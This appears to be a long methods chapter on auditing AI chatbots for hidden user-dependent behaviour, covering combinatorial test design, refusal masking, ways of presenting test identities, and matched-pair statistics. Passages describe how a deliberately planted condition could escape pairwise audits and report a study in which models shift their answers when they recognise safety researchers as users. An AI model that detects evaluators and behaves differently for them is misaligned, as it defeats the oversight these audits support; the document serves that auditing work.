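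The rule is unproven for language models and may not carry over to them. In ordinary code, a faulty instruction often sits behind a couple of explicit tests, such as "pressure below 10 and volume above 300". A language model computes its answer from the whole text at once and need not contain such tests. Even a simple filter that adds up weak signs of risk and refuses above a threshold can be hard to test this way. If it takes six signs to reach the threshold, the refusal looks from outside like a six-way interaction. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limited their argument to software that does not depend on complicated sequences of events, and a long conversation is such a sequence. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) treat the idea that few factors cause most failures as an assumption when they discuss combinatorial testing of deep learning systems.

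The most relevant evidence comes from *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 open models filled in questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people who varied in six attributes, including caste, religion and gender identity. On average, only 3.0% of the 738 pairs of values tested had an effect beyond the sum of the two separate effects. This fits the interaction rule, but the study tested no triples, so it doesn't show whether higher-order interactions are rare. The 3.0% may also be too low. The main test lacked the data to detect an interaction between caste and class, which the researchers found in 12 of the 13 models when they changed attributes within the same persona.

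Even a well-supported rule would not restrict an adversary, because the rule describes mistakes. Someone who plants a condition deliberately can choose how many attributes it needs. If it requires particular values of all eight attributes in the example, an array of 20 identities has about a 0.1% chance of containing the right one, and testing 320 identities raises that chance only to 1.9%. A condition this narrow affects very few people, so it would be a poor way to influence an election, but it could still be used to sabotage one person's code.

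### How the choice of factors changes the guarantee

Two auditors can both report that they covered every pair of values but have run very different tests, because coverage depends on how they define the factors. Wan and Wang (2026) demonstrate this in *M3-Test* with models that answer questions about images. They degraded each image in 20 ways (five kinds of damage, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways (five kinds of text error at four strengths). If image degradation and question degradation are treated as two factors with 20 values each, pairwise coverage requires all 400 combinations. If kind and strength are separate factors, there are four factors with 5, 4, 5 and 4 values, and 25 combinations are enough.

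Wan and Wang ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions, so they could check what the smaller arrays missed. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly both in their original form and under each degradation applied alone. The two Qwen models in the study answered 26–29% of those questions incorrectly under at least one combination. Testing with the 25-row arrays caught 53–57% of the affected questions on average, compared with about 43% for random selection. Testing the strongest degradations first caught 65–68%, more than the best of the 64 pairwise arrays they tried. The failures tended to occur at particular combinations of all four factors, which a pairwise array may not include.

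These are small models and image questions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often user attributes interact. But the choice of factors works the same way for users. The age attribute in the example combines the age group the system assigns with the source of that information. A pairwise array therefore includes a user estimated to be under 18 in each of the four countries. If the auditor split age group and source into separate attributes, each of those cases would combine three attributes, including country, and a pairwise array could omit some of them. When a policy treats estimated and stated ages differently, the auditor should keep age group and source in one attribute or raise the array's strength.

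Values can also be too coarse. The NIST tutorial describes a cash machine that should allow withdrawals of up to $300, but the programmer wrote "less than 300". Only a test at exactly $300 would find this error. Testers therefore choose values at and around each boundary in the specification. For rules about teenagers, the useful ages are 12, 13, 17 and 18. A tester who used only 15 and 40 could cover every pair of values and not discover that the system treats 17-year-olds as adults. Countries have no such boundaries, so using Germany to represent the European Union assumes that the system treats all member countries alike.

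Attributes missing from the list are tested only by accident. If every test identity has an American name, an array of any strength offers no protection against a condition that depends on names. Secret phrases and other triggers that nobody would think to list need a different kind of search.

The auditor also has to decide whether to treat the prompt's topic as an attribute. In the example, all 200 prompts go to every identity, so the guarantee holds for each prompt separately, but it does not extend to subjects that none of the prompts raise. To save money, the auditor could sort the prompts into ten topics of twenty and make topic a ninth attribute. The pairwise minimum rises to 50 rows, but each row now needs only the twenty prompts on its topic, so the total falls from 20,000 responses to 5,000. However, the cheaper design could miss a chatbot that steered free-plan users in Brazil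 only when they asked about medicines, because it might not include any prompts about medicines sent as a free-plan user in Brazil. The original design would include them, as long as the 200 prompts contained a suitable question.

### When an intended refusal hides a fault

An array can contain a combination and still give the auditor no information about it. Suppose one of the prompts asks for a comparison of wine-delivery services. The system correctly declines to help teenagers with this, but it wrongly steers free-plan users in Brazil to one merchant. If the array's only free-plan identity in Brazil is a teenager, the correct refusal masks the fault, and the auditor marks the row as passed.

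In the eight-attribute example, this would certainly affect some combinations. In a pairwise array with 20 rows, each of the five age values appears in exactly four rows, once with each of the four countries. Two of those values lead to the teenage version, so the system refuses the wine prompt in eight rows. Plan and country combine in 16 ways, and the other 12 rows can include at most 12 of them. At least four combinations of plan and country therefore appear only in rows where the system refuses to answer, even though the array includes every pair.

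To remove the masking, the auditor records those refusals as missing observations instead of passes, lists the pairs that appear in no answered row, and generates extra rows for them with age restricted to the three adult or unknown values. *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* describes a tool that can extend an existing set of tests in this way. The auditor needs at least four extra rows here. They add little work, because only the prompts that the system refuses to teenagers have to be run again. With 20 such prompts and five samples of each per row, four rows require 400 responses.

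Adding more rows cannot eliminate some cases of masking. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) formally defines a set of combinations as masking a combination T if T is not in the set and every valid test that contains T also contains some member of the set. If the merchant fault affected only teenagers in Brazil, every identity that could trigger it would also trigger the refusal. The auditor would then need a prompt that the system answers for teenagers, such as a comparison of grocery services, or permission to test with the filter switched off. That permission is worth requesting because the existing fault could appear if the developer later relaxed the filter.

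### From a failing identity to the responsible combination

Suppose the extra rows reveal that the system steers a verified adult in Brazil who is on the free plan, has no professional standing, mentions a government employer, uses the app, writes in standard English and has an empty history. Any one of these eight values, or any combination of them, could be responsible, which makes 255 possible causes.

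The existing results eliminate many candidate combinations. The NIST tutorial's rule removes every combination that appears in a passing test, because a combination that always triggers the fault could not appear in one. If other users in Brazil got fair answers, being in Brazil is not enough by itself to trigger the fault. The rule assumes that a system always gives the same output for the same input, but language models do not. If the fault appears in 30% of answers, five samples of one prompt will all look clean about 17% of the time, and the auditor will wrongly clear the combination. The auditor therefore needs to decide how many responses to collect for each identity before eliminating any combinations.

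The auditor can narrow the remaining possibilities with eight new identities, each changing a different one of the failing identity's eight attributes. If changing either the country or the plan stops the steering, and none of the other six changes does, the likely condition is "Brazil and free plan". The auditor can then test this by giving those two values to a very different identity, such as an approved defender in the API who writes in dialect, and checking whether the steering returns.

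This procedure can give misleading results in two cases. If two conditions both trigger the fault in the same row, changing a single attribute may leave one of them active, so no attribute appears to matter. Changing several attributes together will separate the two conditions. A replacement value may also trigger the same fault through a different condition, so trying more than one replacement for each attribute is safer.

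Masking is a problem here too. If the auditor replaces "verified adult" with a teenage birth date, the system refuses and the steering disappears, so age looks like part of the condition when it isn't. The NIST tutorial gives a similar example in a few lines of code. A fault depends on two variables, c and d, but an earlier instruction sometimes returns a result before the program reaches the faulty line. Automated elimination attributes the fault to two different three-variable combinations, each of which includes an extra variable that only determines whether that line runs. When auditors vary age, they should use only values for which the system answers the prompt.

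The auditor also has to check that a combination of attributes has an effect beyond the separate effects of each attribute. Many audits report a combined effect whenever people with two attributes fare worse than people with either one alone. Rahul and colleagues show that two independent effects can satisfy this test. On artificial data with no interactions, the test flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs, while their own method, which compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09.

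When each combination is equally common, their measure of interaction is the average for the combination, minus the average for each of its attributes, plus the overall average. Testers can apply the same logic to four identities. Suppose answers score 90 for a paying American, 87 for a free-plan American and 86 for a paying Brazilian. If the effects of plan and country add, a free-plan Brazilian should get 83 (90 − 3 − 4). A score of 83 therefore points to two separate undeclared conditions, one for plan and one for country, and the developer has to fix both. A score of 70 would mean that the combination has an additional effect.

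### When some combinations deserve more tests

A covering array guarantees the same minimum number of tests for every combination of a given size. This is reasonable when the auditor has no idea where the faults are, or needs to state exactly which combinations an audit included. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites and found that, at least for ordinary software, the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

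Good records from earlier tests can guide the choice of combinations for later ones. Wan and Wang ranked combinations by how often they had caused failures in other models, then used the ranking on a new model and new images. With 25 queries per question, they found about 80% of the affected questions for the Qwen models, far more than the pairwise arrays found. But collecting the results for the ranking took at least 327,000 calls to the other models. The method makes most sense for a developer or auditor who already has complete results for earlier versions of a system.

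Adaptive sampling instead uses results from the current system as they arrive. Arif and colleagues test disturbances singly and in pairs, then train a predictor to estimate the effect of three or four at once. On four image tasks and one language task, the predictor's overall estimates were within 7% of the true values, and the method needed 60–80% fewer model runs. An auditor could use a similar predictor to decide which triples of user attributes to test first. It would do little to help find a planted condition that requires three attributes, because the system would behave normally in tests of single attributes and pairs.

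Risk can also mean the size of the harm. A wrong answer about medication for a teenager deserves more tests than a slightly worse restaurant recommendation for an adult, even if both are equally likely. The auditor may also want to weight combinations by how many real users have them, though this can leave small groups with hardly any tests.

These approaches work best when added to a pairwise array. In the example, a budget of 100,000 responses is enough to test 100 identities. A pairwise array would use about 23, leaving 77, which is probably too few to cover all triples. The auditor should use some of the 77 for extra rows for masked combinations and for following up failures, and most of the rest for the combinations with the greatest potential for harm. At least a few should be picked at random, because a developer who has read earlier audits may be able to guess which combinations a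 risk-based search will cover.

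## Presenting test identities the system will act on

A row in a covering array, such as "teenager, Brazil, free plan", only describes a user. The auditor has to turn each row into signals the system responds to, such as an e-mail address, a stored memory or an account. If a signal never arrives, or reaches the model but not the filter that applies the rule, the auditor will count the combination as covered even though the system never treated the tester as that kind of user.

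The table below compares seven ways to present an identity. Several can use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model without going through the consumer app.

| Method | What it tests | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the prompt | Whether the system acts on a user's unproven claim | Rules that depend on account data or verification | Any chat window or API |
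| System-prompt field | How the model treats a user whom the operator describes | Routers, filters and age estimates in the finished product | API |
| Memory file or profile | The effect of remembered facts | How the product writes and retrieves its own memories | API, or a product with editable memory |
| Aged or verified account | The whole product, including rules on age or professional standing | Identities that the auditor cannot honestly verify | Product accounts, and often the developer's help |
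| Recruited users | What actual people receive | Rare combinations, and which attribute caused a difference | Participants, their consent and usually ethics approval |
| Implicit cues | Whether the system infers an attribute and acts on it | What exactly the system inferred | Any chat window or API |
| Steering | Whether the output depends on the model's internal representation of an attribute | Everything outside the model | Weights and activations |

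### Identities written as text

The easiest test identity to create is a few lines of text, but the surrounding context can change the result. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often 14 models agreed with a user who needed correcting. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised it, even when the persona belonged to someone else, whereas long analytical text with no persona lowered it slightly. An auditor who compares a described user with an empty context may therefore be measuring the effect of having any persona at all. It is safer to give both users in a matched pair a profile of the same length in the same position, and to change only the attribute under test.

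In consumer products, auditors can use custom instructions and memory to set up test identities that carry over into new chats. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used both features to give ChatGPT three personas, two with political leanings and one neutral. Hand-written memories are probably thinner than real ones, though. Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a request from the user, and 52% contained psychological insights about the person, which a test memory listing only a name, a job and a city would lack. Auditors can make test memories more realistic by holding ordinary conversations in character, letting the product write its own memories, and copying those into later tests.

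In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested how closely simulated users resemble real ones by having 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same prompts into their own accounts. On a question about which companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers but 35% of the answers real users received. The researchers also simulated users through the API by adding random past chats, past chats relevant to the question, or a written profile. Both kinds of chats produced less variety than real accounts did, so they may understate how much a product personalizes. Profiles tended to produce more variety, so they may exaggerate it. Both models are now old, and even a method that matched the overall variety would not prove that a simulated teenager gets the answers a real teenager gets.

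Test users can also reveal an identity without stating it. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit in which AI-simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The users had different political views but never named their ideology, and the audit found consistent pandering to the views they revealed. However, two such users write different messages, so the answers they get would differ even if the system inferred nothing about them. Auditors can remove part of this problem by ending every conversation with the same question and comparing only the final answers. The cues also have to fit the rest of the identity. If a system prompt describes a child but the messages are about choosing a pension, the audit tests how the model handles a contradiction and provides little evidence of how it treats children.

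### What the programming interface leaves out

An API request usually reaches the model without the layers that a consumer product adds, such as a hidden system prompt, a router, filters and memory. Those layers apply many declared conditions. For example, ChatGPT's age estimate relies on account data that an API request does not contain.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how far ChatGPT and the API can diverge when a user is sliding into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. An AI model played the user, starting from 14 opening prompts. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand, and a program sent messages to the API versions of the same models. Testing two models through both channels produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion,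 and four helpful ones, such as recommending outside help.

The API version of GPT‑4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior as the chat version, and the chat version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT‑5, the chat version did somewhat worse than the API version, though the gap was smaller. An auditor therefore cannot correct API results by adding a fixed amount. OpenAI had described these API models in its documentation as a way to evaluate what ChatGPT users get, so Kirgis and colleagues had chosen the closest match available. They also point out that OpenAI's router moves sensitive conversations to different models, and that outsiders cannot test the router with automated programs at scale.

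The same API model can change too. In August 2025, the GPT‑5 API model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior on another benchmark, and by October Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Their study is small and its human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but noise seems unlikely to explain a reversal that large. Both halves of a matched pair should therefore run at nearly the same time.

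Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found a smaller but more general gap. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks, sending each question to the API and the chatbot within seconds. API scores averaged 3.4 points higher, but some gaps were much larger. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user regardless of the facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API. For the five systems whose hidden system prompts had circulated publicly, adding those prompts to the API requests reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the chatbot served the same version of each model, so different models may explain part of the gap. This matters little to an auditor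 of the product, because its users get whatever version it serves.

A developer can also dismiss API results. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this with an October 2026 study of voting advice, saying it did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

Testing the product itself is slow, and Wang, Baumann and colleagues warn that terms of service may restrict automated browsing. They limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that rate, the 20,000 responses for the pairwise array in the earlier example would take almost 17 days of continuous querying. A reasonable compromise is to screen many identities through the API and repeat the most important ones in the product. The repeats should include some identities that showed no difference in the API, because a condition in the router or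 a filter may not show up there.

A session without history isn't neutral either, because it represents a user with no past conversations. Both studies ran their chat tests this way, which makes the comparison with an API fair. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that between two rounds of a study of election answers, Google's AI began showing only links in incognito mode for election queries where it had previously written summaries. An auditor who tested only in incognito mode could not have told whether signed-in users had lost the summaries too.

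Accounts with a history avoid this problem but take weeks to prepare. This can be worthwhile, because some behavior, such as ChatGPT's parental alerts, appeared only in accounts with a long history. Verified accounts are harder to obtain. An adult auditor cannot honestly pass an age check as a fifteen-year-old or a vetting process as a hospital's security team. The auditor needs either a real member of the group or a test account from the developer, but a developer that issues the account knows which user is the auditor.

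### The Princeton audit of election answers

Constructed histories may also differ from real ones in ways nobody notices. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) avoided this by running its tests in real people's accounts. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives the results, which CITP describes as preliminary.

Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then used each participant's own account to ask about the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, whom to vote for and local election news. It asked each question four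 times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part.

Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side), without being told whether memory had been on. ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory, so the researchers used the two memory-off answers to estimate that variation. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without it, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party.

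The shift toward the user's own side is the more informative result. Memory might widen the differences between answers just by making them more erratic, but random variation would not favor the user's party. The statistical evidence for this shift is weaker, however, since it is significant at the usual 5% level, while the 0.12 figure is significant at the 0.1% level. Both effects are small. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is roughly equivalent to one answer in twelve moving a full point toward the user's party while the others stay the same.

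The judges found that ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice. CITP suggests that the slant comes from what the answers emphasize, because it found no substantial differences in their sources or tone. In an earlier version of this part of the analysis, CITP reported that answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quoted that version on November 10.

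Each participant served as their own comparison, so the design isolates the effect of memory well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of politics. A Democrat's stored memories may also mention a city, a job and a church, and any of these could have changed the answers. CITP notes that even with memory off, ChatGPT can often still access the user's full name and general location. The comparison will miss any effect these have on the answers because they are present whether memory is on or off.

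Recruiting users is also a poor way to fill the rows of an array that describe rare users. An auditor might search for months for a vetted security defender in Brazil whom the age estimate has mistaken for a teenager. Volunteers could also lose their accounts for sending dangerous prompts, such as requests for exploit code. Wang, Ho and Koyejo limited their survey to 13 prompts because participants in the pilot dropped out of longer versions.

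### Changing the model's representation of the user directly

An auditor with access to a model's internals doesn't need any signal from the user. The auditor can instead steer the model, which means changing its activations while it runs to strengthen or weaken a concept such as gender. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) turns this into an audit procedure and illustrates it with a bank that uses a model to rate loan applicants.

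1. The auditor describes how the bank uses the model.
2. The auditor states the requirement, which here is that gender should not affect the rating.
3. The auditor writes test cases from applicants' financial profiles.
4. From a separate set of texts with more and less gendered language, the auditor computes a steering vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to gender.
5. The auditor removes explicit mentions of gender from each case and runs it with different amounts of the steering vector.
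6. The auditor compares the average change in the ratings with a threshold.

Let h be the activations for one case, v the steering vector, v̂ the same vector scaled to length one, and ρ the amount of h that already lies in that direction. The test replaces h with

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv.

Subtracting ρv̂ moves the case to a neutral point, and varying λ between −1 and 1 moves it toward one gender or the other. If the rating changes with λ, the model's decision depends on the concept.

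Cyberey and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks: court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They consistently found substantial dependence on protected attributes, even in settings where changing words suggested little or no bias. A likely reason is that many words besides "he" and "she" carry information about gender, and a tester who swaps only the obvious ones leaves the rest unchanged.

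Their test cases involve people described in a file, so using the method on the person typing still needs testing. It could help to find an undeclared dependence on, say, the user's country or wealth. It would be less useful for declared conditions, because steering a model toward "teenager" does not set the age flag on an account, and a rule that reads the flag would stay inactive. A positive result also needs a follow-up with ordinary signals, because the model may never represent any real user as strongly as the steering vector does.

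### When the system recognizes the tester

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

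An AI system can often recognize a tester more easily, because the text it reads may include the tester's name or employer. It could also respond to that information even if no one programmed it to. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in *User awareness in frontier models*, a study for the research organization Transluce. User awareness is a model's ability to work out whom it is talking to and act on that information.

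The researchers prepared 280 identities in four groups of 70. The first group was well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers. The second gave each of them an invented "twin" with the same employer but an ordinary name. The other two groups were celebrities from outside AI and invented members of the public. Comparing a well-known person with their twin isolates the effect of the name, and comparing the twin with a member of the public isolates the effect of the employer.

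The researchers presented the identities through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which already puts a signed-in user's e-mail address in the text the model reads. They inserted each identity's address there, named the working folder after the user, and added a memory file with the person's name and background. When they asked Claude about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61–71% of the famous people.

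Each identity was then used in four tasks of about 100 items each, all unrelated to who was asking. The table shows the average shift for well-known people in AI relative to the general public.

| Task | What the researchers measured | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to do in a dilemma | Claude's confidence that it would really act that way | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimating its own ability | Claude's estimated chance of solving a very hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
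| Grading an assistant's answer | Score out of 10 | −0.11 |
| Handling a borderline harmful request | Rate of outright refusal | Little change |

Claude also reasoned more often before answering, by 4 points in the dilemmas and 10 points on borderline requests. The twins' results shifted in the same direction, but less, so an employer's name has some effect without a famous person attached. An e-mail address alone produced the same general pattern.

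Some identities had larger effects than the averages suggest. When Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 identities by the overall size of the effect, the 23 safety researchers took the top five places and eight of the top ten. Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, produced the largest shifts. For Askell, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points, the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points, and it was suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI, drew 14 points more suspicion than the average user. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that any of these people had sought different treatment, and they consider the behavior almost certainly an unintended result of training.

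To test whether this happened only with Claude Sonnet, the researchers compared Askell with four invented users, two with Anthropic addresses and two with Gmail addresses, on 24 models from six families. Compared with the Gmail users, her identity made 22 of the 24 models less confident and led 21 or 22 to give lower grades, depending on how the researchers presented the answer to be graded. After correction for multiple comparisons, 12 to 16 of the decreases on each measure remained significant, and no model shifted significantly in the opposite direction. The people with the largest effects vary between models, so an auditor can't reuse one list of sensitive names for every system. In a run of all 280 identities on the Chinese model GLM‑5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th.

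The models' written reasoning rarely shows any of this. In the main Claude runs, the models mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%) and the possibility of a test in 213 (1.5%). The true rates may be higher, because some of this reasoning was available only as a summary. Among the 24 models, older ones mentioned the user more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning about Askell's prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT‑5.4 did so in under 2%, though their behavior still shifted significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

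A stated profession is a poor substitute for a recognizable name. When the researchers stated that an unknown user tests models for misaligned behavior, Claude's confidence fell by 3.82 points with reasoning on and by 1.70 with it off. Famous names kept at least 80% of their effect without reasoning. For some users with a stated profession, Claude's reasoning discussed evaluation in up to 48% of responses. A prompt that begins "I am a safety evaluator" therefore seems to work largely through reasoning that a monitor could read, whereas a recognized name mostly doesn't.

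Most of these effects are small, and nobody has shown that they are harmful. The tasks measured Claude's statements about itself and its responses to fixed prompts, which may not predict how well it does real work for the same people. A pilot found no effect on tasks with more objective answers, such as judging whether a transcript showed cheating. The results still matter for audits because Claude's responses shifted most for the people most likely to test it. A safety researcher who used their own account would probably have found Claude slightly less sure of itself than the public does.

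### Building identities and checking that they worked

An auditor can test for recognition by adding an attribute to the array with the values "linked to an evaluator" and "not linked". Adding it to the eight-attribute example leaves the pairwise minimum at 20 identities. An unlinked account needs an e-mail address, a payment card and a network connection that do not lead back to the auditing organization. It also needs unfamiliar prompts, because a developer could recognize a published benchmark. Zhong and colleagues note that models can identify some authors from their writing style alone, so people outside the audit team should write some of the prompts. The developer can agree in advance that such accounts will exist without learning which ones they are.

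Each row of the array should include several test identities with different names, addresses and backgrounds. On GLM‑5.2, an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had the second-largest effect of all 280 identities. The same identity ranked 37th on Claude. If that person had been the only test identity in a row, the auditor might have attributed the shift to age or country. The exact address also matters, since Askell's published e-mail address reduced Claude's suspicion by 11 points, while one that the researchers made up from her name and employer reduced it by only 3.3.

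Some identities should be recognizable people, since invented names cannot reveal a condition that favors or harms a real person. Politicians, journalists, regulators and executives of rival companies are obvious choices besides AI researchers. The auditor should present these identities as text in an API request or an isolated copy of the software, as Zhong and colleagues did, and should not open live accounts in real people's names. If an AI model grades the answers, the auditor should remove the user's identity first, or the grading model's bias about a name could be mistaken for a difference in the system under test.

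When two identities get the same answer, the auditor must also determine whether the system treated them equally or failed to detect the difference. One check is to ask the model to describe the user, in a separate session because the question draws attention to the identity. A model may also hold information about a user that it does not report. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to extract what a model represents about its user from its activations. The decoders worked better than asking the model directly, but they require white-box access.

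For a declared condition, the auditor can send a control prompt whose answer should change, such as the React exploit request from an account with security approval. The control has to reach the part of the system that applies the rule. Asking ChatGPT the user's age would not have revealed the failure that the Youth AI Safety Institute found, because the chatbot had the stated age but the account stayed on the adult version.

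Partial uptake is harder to notice because it makes real differences look smaller. If the system registers an identity in only 60% of runs, a true difference of 10 points will look like 6. The auditor should record how often the checks succeeded for each identity and report that rate next to the measured difference.

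## Measuring whether two users are treated differently

Once the auditor has checked that the system registers both identities, the basic comparison is a matched pair, in which the auditor sends the same prompt as each user. The auditor can learn little from one pair, because a chatbot seldom gives even the same user the same answer twice. With many pairs, some will differ noticeably just by chance. An audit published in October 2026 shows what matched pairs can reveal and how easily people can misread them.

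### Financial advice for invented Indians

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from OpenAI's GPT‑4o to a request for financial advice in which only the description of the person asking changed. GPT‑4o also had to estimate the person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice, and Mahajan added these up as "total resources". In this counterfactual design, every man in the data has a female counterpart with the same age, education and other attributes, so comparing them shows how the answers change when only the gender label does.

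The audit has three sets of personas. The gaps below are how much more GPT‑4o gave men than women.

| Set | Answers | Ages | Average gap before advice | Average gap after advice | Median gap before advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 1,404 | 18–70 | 60.1% | 46.8% | 8% |
| Gender and caste | 7,020 | 18–70 | 69.9% | 49.4% | 0% |
| Gender and district | 23,310 | None over 25 | 2.5% | 7.9% | 0% |

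Caste labels also had a separate effect. After advice, GPT‑4o's estimates were 72,600 rupees lower for people labeled Other Backward Classes (OBC), an official category of disadvantaged groups, than for those labeled "General". They were about 114,000 rupees lower for Scheduled Castes and about 113,000 rupees lower for Scheduled Tribes.

Swapping "man" for "woman" isolates the label's effect on GPT‑4o's answers to personas described this way, but it does not show what real women receive. A real woman asking for advice would often state her income, but GPT‑4o had to guess these personas' incomes. In the gender-only set, about four-fifths of the 123,300-rupee gap after advice already existed before the advice. A follow-up could give both people the same income and savings, so that any remaining gap would have to come from the advice. Real women may also phrase their questions differently from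 men, which swapping a label cannot capture. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) describes a study in which economists at MIT and Stanford addressed this by having 1,000 US adults write their own prompts.

The design is also less able to isolate causes when the comparison is between sets. Mahajan attributes the small gap in the district set to geography, arguing that GPT‑4o relies less on gender when it is told where someone lives. But that set contains nobody over 25. (The paper's text says the caste set was fixed at 25, but its tables show otherwise.) Among 25-year-olds in the gender-only set, the median gap before advice was zero even though no district was given. Age could therefore explain much of the difference between the sets, and comparing only their 25-year-olds would help to test this.

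### The noise floor

The male and female answers in each pair had an average text similarity of 0.44, on a scale where 1 means two answers use the same words in the same proportions. Mahajan treats this as a sign of substantially different advice. But the audit collected only one answer per persona, so nobody knows how similar two answers to the same persona would have been. If that figure were 0.70, the gender label would have had a large effect on the wording, but if it were also 0.44, the label would have had no visible effect.

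The noise floor is how much answers differ when the same prompt is repeated under the same identity. To measure it, the auditor sends each prompt at least twice as user A and twice as user B, then calculates

excess difference = D(A,B) − ½[D(A,A) + D(B,B)],

where D(A,B) is the average difference between an answer to A and an answer to B, and D(A,A) and D(B,B) are the averages between two separate answers to the same user. Princeton's election audit used a similar comparison when it asked each question twice with memory off.

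The excess will rarely be exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large it could be by chance. The auditor can estimate this by shuffling the labels "A" and "B" among the answers to each prompt and recalculating the excess, perhaps a thousand times. If only 10 of the 1,000 shuffles give an excess at least as large as the real one, chance alone would produce such a result about 1% of the time, a probability called the p-value.

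The missing repeats matter less for the rupee estimates than for text similarity. Random variation should favor men about as often as women, so its effect on the estimates mostly cancels out over 702 pairs. But it makes any two texts less similar, so averaging over many pairs doesn't remove its effect on similarity.

### Fixing the measures and hiding the identity

In the gender-only set, men's average wealth before advice was 60.1% higher than women's, but their median wealth was only 8% higher, at 27,000 rupees against 25,000. GPT‑4o gave 70-year-olds average wealth of 699,000 rupees, compared with under 14,000 for 25-year-olds, so older personas strongly influence the average. Both gender gaps are correct, so an auditor who chose between the average and the median after seeing both could report either the large gap or the small one.

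The auditor should write down the outcome measures before sending any prompts. For a rule about security work, these might be the refusal rate, the share of patches that pass a fixed set of tests and the share with a security hole. The plan should also say how many responses to collect, when to exclude a response and which statistical test to use. The auditor can still look for other patterns, but should confirm anything that turns up with fresh responses.

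Some measures need a grader, who could be influenced by knowing which user received which answer. Mahajan used a language model to judge whether matched answers were biased, and the model's input apparently identified which answer was for the man. The model found bias in about 96% of the gender-only pairs. A human review agreed with 97% of 200 sampled judgments, but if the sample resembled those pairs, a reviewer who called every pair biased would have agreed about as often.

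A better procedure is to show the grader two unlabeled answers in random order and mix in pairs in which both answers went to the same user. If the grader finds bias in 90% of those pairs as well, its verdicts are nearly worthless. Hiding the label may not be enough, because the answers can reveal who the user is. Some of GPT‑4o's advice to women, for example, mentioned programs for elderly women. The auditor can remove such phrases where they don't affect the grade, then ask the grader to guess the user's identity. If the guesses are much better than chance, the grading was not blind, and the report should give the success rate.

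### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing 19 identities with a reference identity on five measures takes 95 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of them would look significant even if the system treated everyone identically. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as Jin and colleagues did, prevents most false alarms, but it also makes real differences much harder to detect. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the differences the auditor reports.

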